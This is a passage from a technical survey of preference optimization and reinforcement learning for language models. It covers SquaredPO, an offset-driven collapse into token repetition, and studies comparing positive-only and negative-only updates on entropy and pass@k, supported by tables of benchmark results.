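$$L_{\text{SquaredPO}} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\frac{\beta}{t^+} \log t^+ - \frac{\beta}{t^-} \log t^-\right)$$

This resembles DPO with a separate, changing $\beta$ for each answer. If the preferred answer drops to a tenth of its reference probability, its effective $\beta$ becomes ten times as large. Pipano and colleagues expect this increase to counteract the fall.

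They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on Reddit summaries and had GPT-4 compare its summaries with those from the original model. They also tested χPO, an earlier variant with its lowest point at about 0.57:

| Epochs | Win rate, SquaredPO | Win rate, χPO | Win rate, DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.8% | 51.2% | 51.8% |
| 2 | 50.6% | 48.9% | 45.0% |
| 4 | 51.0% | 48.3% | 34.7% |

SquaredPO prevented the decline that came with longer training, but its summaries were barely better than the original model's. After one epoch, it scored almost the same as DPO on two general benchmarks. The researchers used standard DPO settings without tuning them for SquaredPO.

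Preferred answers still lost probability under SquaredPO, though much less than under DPO. Of the preferred answers that became less likely in the first epoch, 99.6% kept losing probability in each of the next three epochs under DPO, compared with 4.2% under SquaredPO. In a smaller Qwen model trained on UltraFeedback, the figures were 35.6% and 1.6%.

Pipano and colleagues say that their condition is necessary to prevent displacement but that they have not shown it to be sufficient. The formula gives reason to doubt that it is, because the SquaredPO loss can decrease even when the log-ratios of both answers fall. For example, if they fall from +1 and −1 to −1 and −3, the loss decreases although the ordinary margin stays at 2.

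The benefit may come partly from how soon the updates fade. The experiments used $\beta = 0.01$. At that setting, SquaredPO's updates almost stop if the rejected answer falls by 6 nats while the preferred one stays at its reference probability, whereas DPO's updates would still have 97% of their initial weight.

### How a shared shift can destroy a model's output

In *ECHO*, Li, Javanmardi and colleagues (2026) found a change inside models that lowers the probabilities of both answers together. They trained Llama-2-7B to rank four answers to each prompt about driving. Their loss, like DPO's, depends only on differences between scores, but each score is the answer's average log-probability per token, with no reference model.

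After 504 steps, the model gave the best answer the highest score in 99.5% of 600 unseen lists. But 96% of the text samples it wrote were degenerate, mostly repeating the token "textt". Fourteen of 17 base models, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, collapsed within six times this amount of training. Twelve repeated a single token, and two cycled through forms of "collision" or "crash". Two of the three that did not collapse received at most half as much training as the longest runs.

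To find the cause, Li and colleagues compared each model's final hidden embeddings before and after training. Much of the change was the same vector at every position, for every prompt and for both good and bad answers. They call this vector the common-mode offset.

Adding a vector $b$ to every hidden embedding adds $W_j \cdot b$ to the logit of token $j$ at every position. If this greatly raises the logit of the token "textt", the softmax denominator grows and ordinary tokens lose probability. Good and bad answers both consist of ordinary tokens, so both become less likely.

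Li and colleagues measured this by adding the offsets from four collapsed models to the original models' hidden embeddings. The table shows the resulting changes in nats per token:

| Model and data | Preferred answer | Rejected answers | Average size of margin change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, driving | −65.1 | −65.2 | 0.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, UltraFeedback | −29.2 | −30.1 | 1.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, UltraFeedback | −26.0 | −27.1 | 2.7 |
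| Llama-2-7B, UltraFeedback | −14.5 | −15.2 | 1.4 |

Several interventions show that the offset causes the repetition. Adding it to an untrained copy of the base model made the same token dominate on every test prompt, while random vectors of the same length did not. In the collapsed Llama-2 model, subtracting half of the offset's effect on the logits reduced degenerate outputs from 100% to 0% on 60 prompts, and the preferred answers regained 8.7 nats per token. The model then wrote normal text, though not in the required answer format, which it had never learned.

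In another intervention, Li and colleagues changed the training by subtracting the offset from the hidden embeddings when scoring rejected answers. Moving the offset toward one token then no longer lowered those answers' scores. The offset kept most of its length, but no single token came to dominate in the main Llama-2 run. This suggests that leaving the overall level free allowed the shared offset to grow, while the pressure to lower rejected answers' scores turned it toward a single token.

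Supervised finetuning alone gave a similar result. It also produced a shared offset, but one that raised no token's logit by more than 3.4.

### Why ordinary DPO did not collapse

DPO's loss doesn't depend on the overall level either, but DPO did not collapse in these experiments. Li and colleagues attribute this to the loss's low "demand", their term for the margin per token at which updates nearly vanish. DPO sums log-probabilities over the whole answer, so a small difference per token produces a large total margin.

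They compared several losses on Llama-2-7B with UltraFeedback pairs. SimPO is a variant of DPO that averages over tokens, drops the reference model and adds a target margin. The win rate is the share of prompts on which a reward model preferred the trained model's answer to the original model's:

| Loss | Passes through the data | Demand, nats per token | Repetitive or nearly empty samples | Win rate |
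|---|---|---|---|---|
| Per-token ranking | 3 | 42 | 99% | 25% |
| Per-token ranking with a reference model | 3 | 42 | 99% | 26% |
| SimPO | 3 | 2.4 | 0.7% | 7% |
| SimPO, all parameters trained | 9 | 2.4 | 80% | 7% |
| DPO | 3 | 0.3 | 3% | 68% |
| DPO | 9 | 0.3 | 1% | 66% |

A reference model did not prevent the collapse, so it can't be what protected DPO. After three passes, SimPO had a low win rate and its samples had turned into strings of unrelated words, which shows that a model can also deteriorate without repeating itself.

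These runs started from base models, whereas developers usually apply preference training after supervised finetuning. When Li and colleagues used SimPO's official settings on a finetuned Llama-3-8B model, no single token came to dominate the output. The win rate still fell from 63% after three passes to 34% after nine, even as the model became better at ranking unseen answers. Ranking accuracy, like the loss, does not measure the overall level. Across 17 UltraFeedback runs, models that ranked answers more accurately tended to write worse ones, with a rank correlation of −0.78.

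If the problem is that the loss leaves the overall level free, adding a supervised term that raises the preferred answer's probability should help. When Llama-2 was trained with such a term on the driving data, only 2% of its samples were degenerate after nine passes, but one rare token still gained 71% of the probability that other tokens had lost. Li and colleagues found that such a token can take over after the end of the desired answer, where the supervised term has no effect. On UltraFeedback, the term raised the win rate of per-token ranking from 25% to 64%.

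DPO-Positive, which adds a penalty when the preferred answer falls below its reference probability, did worse on the driving data. One token received 81% of the lost probability, and 24% of samples were degenerate. Fixing the level of one answer evidently leaves other parts of the distribution unconstrained. Li and colleagues got better results when they kept the supervised term, excluded the offset from the rejected answers' scores and penalized its effect on the logits. The largest share of the lost probability received by any one token then fell to 20%, and it went to an ordinary token.

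### A test of the squeezing account

Squeezing should move probability to the model's most likely remaining answer. In the collapsed models, the winning tokens typically started 17 to 39 nats below the base model's top choice. A gap of 17 nats means a token is about 24 million times less likely than the top choice, so squeezing should have made these tokens even less likely.

The offset explains how rare tokens overtook the favorites. A rare token could dominate only after the offset raised its logit, relative to the original favorite's, by more than the initial gap. In one test, half of the trained offset was enough to do this, but a quarter was not. Ren and Sutherland's proof does not cover such a change because it assumes fixed features. Squeezing could still have contributed later, because penalties on other tokens favor a rare token once it becomes the most likely.

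The results for ordinary DPO fit squeezing much better. About 77% of the probability that tokens lost went to the base model's ten most likely tokens at each position, compared with 2% under per-token ranking. This agrees with Ren and Sutherland's finding that DPO raises the probability of a model's top choices. However, the most likely tokens would also receive most of the lost probability without squeezing if the tokens that gained probability simply shared it in proportion to their existing probabilities.

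## The view that positive updates narrow the model and negative ones keep it varied

Squeezing, similarity and a free overall level all explain how negative updates can damage a model. Zhu and colleagues, who studied reinforcement learning on mathematics, instead attribute narrowing to positive updates. They found that negative updates could improve accuracy even without any reward for correct answers.

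### Right answers only, or wrong answers only

With a reward of +1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, the training loss has one part that raises the total probability of right answers and another that lowers the total probability of wrong ones. Zhu and colleagues trained separate models on each part. They used the 7,500 training problems in MATH, a collection of competition questions, and sampled eight answers to each. Positive-only training discarded the wrong answers, and negative-only training discarded the right ones. They did not subtract the average reward, which would have left no training signal because all the remaining answers had the same reward.

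For comparison, they trained models on both kinds of answer with GRPO and with proximal policy optimization (PPO), an older algorithm that trains a second network to estimate the baseline. The table shows pass@$k$ for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the MATH test set and on AIME 2025, a harder contest:

| Training | MATH, $k$ = 1 | MATH, $k$ = 8 | MATH, $k$ = 256 | AIME, $k$ = 1 | AIME, $k$ = 8 | AIME, $k$ = 256 |
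|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 63.2% | 88.4% | 96.9% | 6.1% | 17.9% | 46.7% |
| Positive-only | 74.1% | 84.1% | 91.2% | 11.6% | 18.6% | 43.3% |
| Negative-only | 75.7% | 90.1% | 96.9% | 10.0% | 24.1% | 53.3% |
| PPO | 76.6% | 89.6% | 96.3% | 8.5% | 22.5% | 43.3% |
| GRPO | 76.3% | 88.4% | 95.5% | 10.3% | 24.0% | 50.0% |

Positive-only training improved accuracy on a single attempt, but Zhu and colleagues report that it fell below the base model for $k$ above 8. On MATH it was already behind at $k$ = 4, and it was 5.7 points behind at the largest $k$. On AIME it stayed within a point of the base model from $k$ = 8 to $k$ = 128. The MATH results are much stronger evidence because AIME has only 30 problems, so the 10-point gap there between positive-only and negative-only training at $k$ = 256 is a difference of three problems.

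Negative-only training nearly matched PPO and GRPO on single attempts and beat both at $k$ = 256. On MATH, it only equaled the base model at $k$ = 256, so it mostly helped the model find answers in fewer attempts, not solve new problems. Zhu and colleagues also conclude that negative updates refine existing knowledge and do not add new behavior.

Entropy on unseen problems followed the same pattern. It fell quickly under positive-only training and stayed close to the base model's level under negative-only training, with PPO and GRPO in between.

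A second experiment tested whether training could bring out an ability that a model was known to have. Qwen3-4B has a thinking mode, in which it reasons at length before answering, and a non-thinking mode. In thinking mode, it scored 94.5% on MATH at pass@1 and 97.8% at pass@64. Zhu and colleagues trained and tested it in non-thinking mode. It scored 94.0% and 98.0% on the same measures after negative-only training, and 93.9% and 98.2% after GRPO. Positive-only training did not improve the model, and it lowered pass@$k$ on MATH and on AMC23, a math contest.

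### Where the probability of a wrong token goes

Zhu and colleagues explain these results one token at a time. Suppose that, partway through a solution, a model's likeliest next token is wrong, but two other tokens would each lead to a correct solution. The table applies one update with $\eta = 1$:

| Next token | Before | After rewarding right token 1 | After penalizing the wrong token |
|---|---|---|---|
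| Wrong | 0.50 | 0.28 | 0.32 |
| Right token 1 | 0.30 | 0.56 | 0.43 |
| Right token 2 | 0.15 | 0.12 | 0.19 |
| Nonsense | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.06 |

The reward lowers the probability of the second right token only because the model did not sample it. Repeated rewards concentrate probability on the first solution the model finds. The penalty raises the probability of both right tokens, and raises the likelier one more, so it redistributes probability according to the model's existing knowledge.

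Zhu and colleagues point out two other benefits of penalties. A penalty only slightly changes a token whose probability is near one, so the model keeps ordinary words and grammar that appear in wrong answers. Negative-only training also stops changing the model's answers to a problem once all the sampled answers are right, whereas positive-only training keeps reinforcing them. They contrast penalties with an entropy bonus, which rewards a model for spreading out its probability. The bonus lowers the logits of the most likely tokens, even correct ones, and raises the logits of implausible tokens.

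The argument assumes that the wrong token is likely and that the next most likely tokens are good alternatives. Even in the example, the nonsense token gains a little probability. The two halves of the loss also have the same average gradient, because the probabilities of right and wrong answers sum to one. The difference in results must therefore come from something the average leaves out, such as which answers the model happens to sample.

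### Weighted-REINFORCE

Negative-only training has a practical weakness. Zhu and colleagues found that performance declined noticeably when they continued it for hundreds of steps. Their remedy, Weighted-REINFORCE, keeps a small positive term:

$$L = \lambda L_{\text{positive}} + L_{\text{negative}}$$

With $\lambda = 1$ this is ordinary REINFORCE. Zhu and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 0.1 and did not see the same decline. On MATH, the method matched PPO's 76.6% at pass@1 and was best or tied for best at every $k$ up to 64. On AIME, it was best or tied for best at every $k$ except 1, and it reached 56.7% at $k$ = 256, solving one more problem than negative-only training. All of these experiments used Qwen models, which are unusually strong at mathematics for their size.

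### Positive advantages and the loss of entropy

Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, traced the loss of entropy to tokens with positive advantages. A model samples its likely tokens most often, so rewards mostly make likely tokens even likelier, and penalties mostly make them less likely. To test this, the researchers trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO on about 17,000 mathematics problems, and repeated the training using only one sign of advantage. They tested the models on five mathematics benchmarks, and on two benchmarks for coding and following instructions:

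| Training | Entropy | Mathematics, average accuracy | Mathematics, pass@64 | Other tasks, average accuracy | Other tasks, pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 20.4% | 68.4% | 13.2% | 55.3% |
| Positive advantages only | 0.015 | 42.3% | 67.7% | 19.6% | 52.5% |
| Negative advantages only | 0.884 | 42.7% | 73.5% | 18.7% | 44.3% |
| GRPO | 0.018 | 45.0% | 71.3% | 21.1% | 52.5% |
| GRPO with entropy-guided reweighting | 0.187 | 45.7% | 73.2% | 19.4% | 50.0% |

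The mathematics results support Zhu and colleagues. But on the other tasks, negative-only training had the lowest pass@64 despite its high entropy. It left average coding accuracy at 3.6%, the same as before training, while positive-only training raised it to 10.9%.

Jin and colleagues suggest controlling entropy by changing the weight on positive advantages. In one version, the weight is zero for the first half of training, then rises steadily to one. In another, it rises a little with each pass through the data. The entropy-guided version starts the weight at zero, adds 0.05 whenever entropy is above a target of 0.2, and subtracts 0.05 whenever it is below. It kept entropy near the target and had the best average mathematics accuracy of the methods they tested, but it beat GRPO by only 0.7 points.

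Positive updates do not always reduce entropy. When Jin and colleagues raised GRPO's upper clipping limit from 1.2 to 1.28, entropy ended at 0.54 instead of 0.018. A token with a probability of 0.9 cannot become 1.2 times as likely, so the higher limit mainly lets rarer tokens gain more probability.

### Models that need both signs

Tang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, repeated the one-sided experiments on three kinds of model. They compared the results with those of DAPO, a variant of GRPO that uses the higher clipping limit and skips questions whose sampled answers are all right or all wrong.

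Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which had already been trained on a lot of mathematical reasoning, improved with only positive or only negative updates, but improved more with both. Negative-only training matched but did not beat DAPO at pass@32. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which had learned to reason by imitating a stronger model, got worse with either kind of update alone. On unseen problems, negative-only training still did less harm than positive-only training, even though its rewards during training were lower.

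Under positive-only training, the general-purpose model Qwen3-8B-Base gave shorter and shorter answers until it guessed the result without any reasoning. Under negative-only training, its reward fluctuated without steady progress, and some of its output became garbled. Tang and colleagues attribute the garbled text to penalties that repeatedly move probability from likely tokens to irrelevant ones. The small gain in the nonsense token's probability in the example above is one step of that process.

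Tang and colleagues also counted how many short sequences of tokens in each answer had never appeared before in training. Negative-only training produced the most new sequences and positive-only training the fewest. They describe this as discovery, but garbled text also contains new sequences, so the count does not show how many were useful.

Their training may have disadvantaged one-sided methods more than Zhu and colleagues' training did. Judging by the batch sizes, they made sixteen updates from each batch of samples, while Zhu and colleagues made four. Later updates in a batch use more outdated answers, because the model has changed since it generated them.

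Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Mirage or Method?*, argue that negative-only training works when the model is already good at the task. They trained one Qwen and one Llama model on mathematics and on logic puzzles. SynLogic is a set of puzzles that neither model could solve at first:

| Model and test | Before | Positive-only | Negative-only | Both (DAPO) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, MATH500 | 40.8% | 70.3% | 68.7% | 71.0% |
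| Qwen2.5-7B, SynLogic | 1.5% | 24.8% | 1.5% | 42.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, MATH500 | 32.5% | 35.7% | 36.9% | 38.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, SynLogic | 0.8% | 13.0% | 0.0% | 21.0% |

On the puzzles, both models improved with positive-only training but not with negative-only training. This fits the token-level argument. Penalizing a wrong answer moves probability to other wrong answers if those are the model's most likely alternatives, whereas rewarding even one right answer makes that answer more likely. Negative-only training kept the Qwen model's entropy high on the puzzles too, but did not improve its accuracy.

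The Llama results on mathematics fit this account less well. Wu and colleagues class Llama on mathematics as a weak match between model and task, yet negative-only training did slightly better there than positive-only training. The support for their account comes mainly from the logic puzzles.

Another possible explanation is that Qwen models had seen the mathematics tests before. When Wu and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-7B the first 60% of each MATH500 question, it completed 21% of the questions word for word. Neither Qwen nor Llama could do this for a set of invented arithmetic operations. Negative-only training still raised Llama's score on those operations from 60.4% to 67.2%, so the method does not depend on memorized questions.

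### Problems the model never solves

GRPO provides no training signal on a question when every sampled answer is wrong, but a fixed penalty for wrong answers would. In *Don't Waste Mistakes*, Feng, Jain and colleagues (2025) penalize these answers, and make the penalty larger when the model was more confident. Their method beat GRPO on MATH with both Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-3B, especially on harder problems.

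*What Drives the Zero-to-One Jump?* (2026) identifies a limit to this approach. If the model gave a sampled token a probability of 0.99, the squared length of the gradient on the logits is at most 0.0002. A penalty ten times as large would still produce a tiny update. Negative updates therefore have little effect on a mistake when the model is nearly certain of every token in it. But many confident mistakes contain a few uncertain tokens, and a larger penalty can still change those.

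### Which tokens benefit

Tang and colleagues multiplied or divided the strength of updates by five on the most and least likely 20% of tokens. As the softmax calculation predicts, entropy fell when they strengthened rewards on likely tokens or penalties on unlikely ones, and rose when they strengthened rewards on unlikely tokens or penalties on likely ones.

A3PO strengthens both kinds of update that increase entropy. It starts by doubling the advantages of the least likely fifth of tokens in right answers and the most likely fifth in wrong answers, then reduces the extra weight to zero over 200 steps. The weight fades because stronger penalties widened the mismatch between the generating and training software, which can destabilize training. On Qwen3-8B-Base, A3PO averaged 53.2% across three mathematics benchmarks. Removing either the change to right answers or the change to wrong answers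 lowered the average to 50.8%.

He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Where Hindsight Credit Can Reside*, sorted tokens by the entropy of the model's prediction at that position instead of by the token's own probability. They prove that this entropy limits how much, on average, the prediction can change after learning whether the answer was right. If the model is almost certain of the next token, whether the whole answer was right can provide little information about that choice.

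They then trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on one group of tokens at a time:

| Tokens trained on | Result on AIME 2024 |
|---|---|
| Right answers, uncertain positions | accuracy and pass@32 kept improving |
| Right answers, confident positions | entropy collapsed; took 5.5 times as many steps to reach the same accuracy |
| Wrong answers, uncertain positions | improved about 1.5 times as fast as with confident positions, and reached higher accuracy |
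| Wrong answers, confident positions | preserved entropy, but improved less |

According to these results, the narrowing that Zhu and colleagues observed comes mostly from rewarding tokens the model was already sure of, while penalties help mostly at positions where the model could have chosen another token.

Yeo and colleagues found the opposite for penalties. Their model improved when they shifted penalties toward confident positions. One important difference is that Yeo and colleagues kept all the positive updates, while He and colleagues removed them. An average over confident positions can also mix very weak updates, where the model sampled its most likely token, with very strong ones, where it sampled a rare token.

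He and colleagues based a method called HAPO on their finding. It strengthens updates at uncertain positions and weakens them at confident ones, by at most 10%. Removing the adjustment for any one of the four groups lowered average accuracy by 0.5 to 1.4 points. Removing it for uncertain positions in wrong answers lowered accuracy the most.

Both studies also tested Weighted-REINFORCE. Their benchmarks differ, so the average accuracies are comparable only within a row:

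| Study and model | GRPO | DAPO | Weighted-REINFORCE | The study's own method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tang and colleagues, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 35.0% | 36.3% | 37.4% | 40.4% |
| Tang and colleagues, Qwen3-8B-Base | 42.5% | 44.1% | 45.3% | 48.7% |
| Tang and colleagues, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 58.9% | 60.1% | 60.9% | 63.4% |
| He and colleagues, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 43.8% | 47.2% | 41.6% | 48.6% |
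| He and colleagues, DeepScaleR-1.5B | 53.9% | 55.1% | 51.8% | 57.0% |

Weighted-REINFORCE beat GRPO in one study and lost to it in the other, but even where it lost, it kept more variety. On AIME 2024, the 7-billion-parameter model in the second study scored 58.2% at pass@32 with Weighted-REINFORCE and 50.8% with GRPO. There is therefore better evidence that Weighted-REINFORCE helps over repeated attempts than that it helps on a single attempt.

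The best balance between positive and negative updates is also unsettled. Zhu and colleagues gave positive updates a tenth of the weight of negative ones, but Tang and colleagues got their best results on the same Qwen2.5 model when positive updates had half the weight of negative ones.

### When right answers are hard to identify

Some checkers give reliable rejections but can't confirm that an answer is right. Negative-only training suits them because it needs only the rejections. *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (2026) scales the penalties on each question according to the share of sampled answers that the checker did not reject. On two models, this method had the highest average pass@16 of the reinforcement learning methods tested, followed by Weighted-REINFORCE. It ranked first in nine of ten comparisons and lost the other to GRPO, on the benchmark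 where the checker missed the most wrong answers and so provided few penalties to learn from.

Open-ended questions have no single right answer. In *EAPO*, Zeng, Li and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on Chinese medical questions and treated an answer as positive if it scored at least the average for its group. The scores combined format, similarity to a doctor's answer and another language model's judgment of the reasoning.

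Positive-only training again reduced entropy and shortened the answers, while negative-only training raised entropy and lengthened them. Which worked better depended on the measure. On one of the two datasets, a language model acting as judge gave positive-only training 0.78 out of 1, GRPO 0.65 and negative-only training 0.54. Negative-only training had the highest word overlap with the reference answers, at 0.19 compared with 0.15 for positive-only training. Word overlap measures closeness to one particular answer, though Zeng and colleagues interpret it as a sign of diversity.

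They recommend giving negative updates about five times the weight of positive ones. That ratio did best on one dataset but had no clear advantage on the other. Their own method adjusts the positive weight during training:

$$w^+ = 0.2 \times \frac{H_{\text{now}}}{H_{\text{start}}}$$

The method gives rewards less weight as entropy falls and more as it rises. This kept entropy steady, while entropy collapsed under GRPO and grew out of control under negative-only training. The effect on the answers was much smaller. The method averaged 0.664 on four similarity scores, compared with 0.662 for negative-only training and 0.655 for GRPO. That average excludes the judge's score, on which negative-only training had done worst.

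## Do negative updates sharpen or flatten the distribution?

Ren and Sutherland found that DPO's penalties concentrate a model's probability on its top choices. Zhu and colleagues found that penalties keep a model's answers varied, and Jin and colleagues measured high entropy when they trained on penalties alone. The simplest explanation for the difference is that the penalized answers were likely in some studies and unlikely in others. In the earlier four-answer example, penalizing the most likely answer widened the distribution, and penalizing any of the other three narrowed it. Training on a model's own samples mostly penalizes likely answers, whereas training on stored datasets often penalizes unlikely ones.

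A short calculation shows how much this explains. Suppose training penalizes every answer from some source equally, and a share $\mu_j$ of those answers are answer $j$. The average change in the logit of $j$ is

$$\Delta z_j = \eta\,(p_j - \mu_j)$$

Penalties therefore push the model away from the source distribution $\mu$. In the example, the model gives A, B, C and D probabilities of 0.60, 0.25, 0.10 and 0.05. If the four answers are equally common in a stored dataset, one average update with $\eta = 1$ raises A's probability to 0.69 and lowers entropy from 1.03 to 0.88. If the answers come from the model itself, $\mu$ equals $p$ and the average change is zero, because A is sampled often enough for its penalties to cancel the narrowing caused by penalties on the other answers.

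The likelihood of the penalized answers can therefore explain why penalties on stored answers sharpen a model's distribution. Whether penalties on the model's own answers flatten it also depends on which of those answers are wrong.

### Rewards and penalties have the same average gradient

Let $P$ be the total probability of all the right answers. Training that rewards right answers with +1 and wrong ones with 0 maximizes the expected reward, $P$. Training that gives wrong answers −1 and right ones 0 maximizes $-(1-P)$, which is $P - 1$. The two objectives differ only by a constant, so their exact on-policy gradients are identical.

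Individual samples still produce very different updates. The table shows how the logits of A, B, C and D change when only B is right and $\eta = 1$:

| Sampled answer | How often | Reward right answers only | Penalize wrong answers only |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | no change | −0.40, +0.25, +0.10, +0.05 |
| B | 25% | −0.60, +0.75, −0.10, −0.05 | no change |
| C | 10% | no change | +0.60, +0.25, −0.90, +0.05 |
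| D | 5% | no change | +0.60, +0.25, +0.10, −0.95 |
| Average | | −0.15, +0.19, −0.03, −0.01 | −0.15, +0.19, −0.03, −0.01 |

Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested this prediction in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* by changing GRPO's baseline. With rewards of 0 and 1, a baseline of 0 leaves only positive updates, and a baseline of 1 leaves only negative ones. They trained on 8 or 1,024 science problems, making a single update per step from eight answers to each of 64 prompts. The positive-only and negative-only versions both reached about the same pass@1 as standard GRPO, and their rewards leveled off similarly.

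This agrees with the equal-gradient argument, but pass@1 doesn't measure whether a model still produces varied answers. Rahman and colleagues point out that Zhu and colleagues saw the advantage of negative-only training mainly in pass@$k$, and on mathematics. Zhu and colleagues also made four updates from each batch of samples, so clipping could have affected their results.

Jin and colleagues' one-sided models also had similar average accuracy in mathematics, despite their very different entropy. Unlike in the other two comparisons, Jin and colleagues subtracted the group average before discarding the updates of one sign. With many samples, the positive part of the gradient on a question is $(1-P)\nabla P$ and the negative part is $P\,\nabla P$, before GRPO divides both by the same standard deviation. The positive part is therefore nine times as large as the negative part on a question that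 the model answers correctly 10% of the time, and one-ninth as large on a question that it answers correctly 90% of the time. As a result, the two models differed in which questions they learned most from, as well as in the sign of their updates.

### Committal baselines

With few samples, two methods that have the same average update can produce different distributions. In the example above, after one step on one sampled answer with $\eta = 1$, entropy averages 1.04 under positive-only training and 1.07 under negative-only training. Applying the average update directly gives 1.08. These differences are small, but on-policy training can amplify them because each update changes which answers the model samples next.

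*Beyond variance reduction* (Chung, Thomas and colleagues, 2020) studied this feedback in bandit problems, where a learner repeatedly picks one of several options and receives its reward. Researchers usually choose a baseline to reduce noise in the gradient. Chung and colleagues compared two baselines that produced equally noisy gradients, one half a point above the least noisy baseline and the other half a point below it.

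In one problem, three options had rewards of 1, 0.7 and 0, and learners began with a strong preference for the worst. With the low baseline, learners quickly settled on one option, which for some was the second best. With the high baseline, all fifteen learners reached the best option, though more slowly.

A low baseline makes most rewards look better than expected, so the learner becomes more likely to repeat whatever it has just tried. Chung and colleagues call this committal behavior. A high baseline makes the learner less likely to repeat its recent choices, which keeps entropy high for longer. They also prove that the baseline with the least noise can leave a learner stuck on an inferior option in a problem where a noisier baseline always leads to the best one.

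In a problem with two options and a baseline of −1, the share of learners that got stuck on the worse option also rose with step size, from 5% to 14% to 22%.

These experiments used natural policy gradient, which divides each update by the probability of the sampled option, so a rare choice causes a very large change. Chung and colleagues saw similar committal behavior with ordinary policy gradient, but they also proved that it converges to the better option in the two-option problem. The proofs that training can get stuck therefore don't carry over directly to language models.

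The general mechanism may still apply here. Positive-only training reinforces whichever right answers the model happens to sample, so the model's commitment to those answers could explain the narrowing that Zhu and colleagues found.

*The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2023) defines an algorithm's committal rate, which measures how quickly it commits to an option it keeps sampling. If the algorithm samples the same option at every step and the total probability of the other options shrinks like $1/t^{\kappa}$ after $t$ steps, its committal rate is $\kappa$. The paper suggests that baselines may help more by reducing this rate than by reducing noise.

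### Repeated updates and clipping

When GRPO makes several updates from one batch of answers, only the first is strictly on-policy. Jin and colleagues varied the number of updates per batch for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, whose entropy on training prompts was 0.37 before training:

| Updates per batch | Entropy after training | Mathematics, average accuracy | Mathematics, pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.118 | 44.1% | 74.4% |
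| 2 | 0.023 | 44.8% | 73.2% |
| 4 | 0.018 | 45.0% | 71.3% |

More updates per batch narrowed the model's distribution and reduced its success over many attempts, with little gain on a single attempt. Entropy also fell with only one update per batch, so repeated updates strengthen the narrowing but are not its only cause.

Clipping also affects entropy. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) isolates this effect by giving answers random rewards, which favor no answer on average. The lower limit, which cuts off penalties, raised entropy, while the upper limit, which cuts off rewards, lowered it. The directions were the same with true rewards on mathematics problems. Removing the upper limit raised entropy, and removing the lower one reduced it.

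Jin and colleagues' results agree. With four updates per batch, entropy was 0.016 when tokens could lose 28% of their probability before clipping, and 0.047 when they could lose only 12%. Penalizing tokens for longer therefore narrowed this model's distribution more, even though negative-only training kept its entropy high.

Positive and negative updates can also differ in size. In asynchronous training, one copy of the model writes answers while another copy learns from them. GRPO's positive and negative advantages add up to zero within a group, but the loss multiplies each one by a log-probability. *ASymPO* (2026) points out that these log-probabilities can drift apart when the training system doesn't compare them with those of the copy that wrote the answers. Either the positive or the negative answers can then dominate the loss and make training unstable.

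### When the answers come from another source

When the answers come from a source other than the model being trained, the choice of baseline affects even the average update. *Asymmetric REINFORCE for off-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (Arnal, Narozniak and colleagues, 2025) studies the simplest version, REINFORCE with a fixed baseline $V$ and no correction for the source of the answers.

If answer $j$ makes up a share $\mu_j$ of the data and $\bar r_\mu$ is the average reward in the data, the average change in its logit is

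$$\Delta z_j = \eta\left[\mu_j (r_j - V) - p_j(\bar r_\mu - V)\right]$$

The first term favors answers with high rewards, and the second shifts every answer in proportion to its current probability. The second term lowers the most likely answer most when $V$ is below the average reward, and raises it most when $V$ is above the average, as happens in squeezing.

Arnal and colleagues calculated where such training ends when each answer has its own logit. Suppose A, B, C and D make up 60%, 25%, 10% and 5% of the data, and both B and C are right. The average reward is 0.35, and their formula gives these results:

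| Baseline $V$ | Final probabilities of A, B, C and D |
|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.35, 0.44, 0.18, 0.03 |
| 0 (rewards only) | 0, 0.71, 0.29, 0 |
| 0.2 | 0, 0.90, 0.10, 0 |
| 0.35 (average reward) | 0, 1, 0, 0 |
| 1 (penalties only) | usually a single answer, which depends on the starting model |

A model trained only with penalties can become certain of a wrong answer. For example, a model that starts with 97% of its probability on a wrong answer A can become certain of A, even though training penalizes every copy of A in the data. Penalties on the other wrong answers raise A's logit, and because A already has most of the probability, they raise it by more than the direct penalty lowers it.

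In these results, a low baseline preserves variety, whereas in on-policy training it made Chung and colleagues' learners commit early. Positive updates on stored answers have a fixed target, so the model stops changing once it matches that target. When the model trains on its own samples, the target shifts as the model changes, so an answer with an early lead can keep becoming more likely.

*Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* explains the benefit in a similar way. Lowering the baseline by $\delta$ adds $\delta \log \pi(y)$ to the objective for every answer, right or wrong. The added term is supervised finetuning on the source's answers, which keeps the model close to them. *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient* (2026) reaches the same conclusion.

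Arnal and colleagues also considered repeated rounds, in which the trained model becomes the next source of answers. With a baseline below the average reward, the expected reward never falls from one round to the next. Training may eliminate a good answer early if the baseline is too close to the average, but progress is slow if it is very low. They recommend lowering the baseline as the data drifts further from the current model, and their experiments with Llama 8B and Qwen 3B supported this.

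*Stabilizing Off-policy LLM Optimization with Prefix Importance Ratio* (2026) later found a less consistent benefit. In one off-policy setting, asymmetric REINFORCE averaged 48.4% on seven mathematics tests, compared with 46.4% for GRPO. It scored higher on four, including MATH500 (79.2% against 70.2%), but lower on the three competition sets, AMC23, AIME 2024 and AIME 2025.

### The covariance law

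A general formula for entropy covers both rewards and penalties. Raising the logit of answer $j$ changes entropy at the rate $-p_j(\log p_j + H)$. Adding up the effects of a small change in every logit gives

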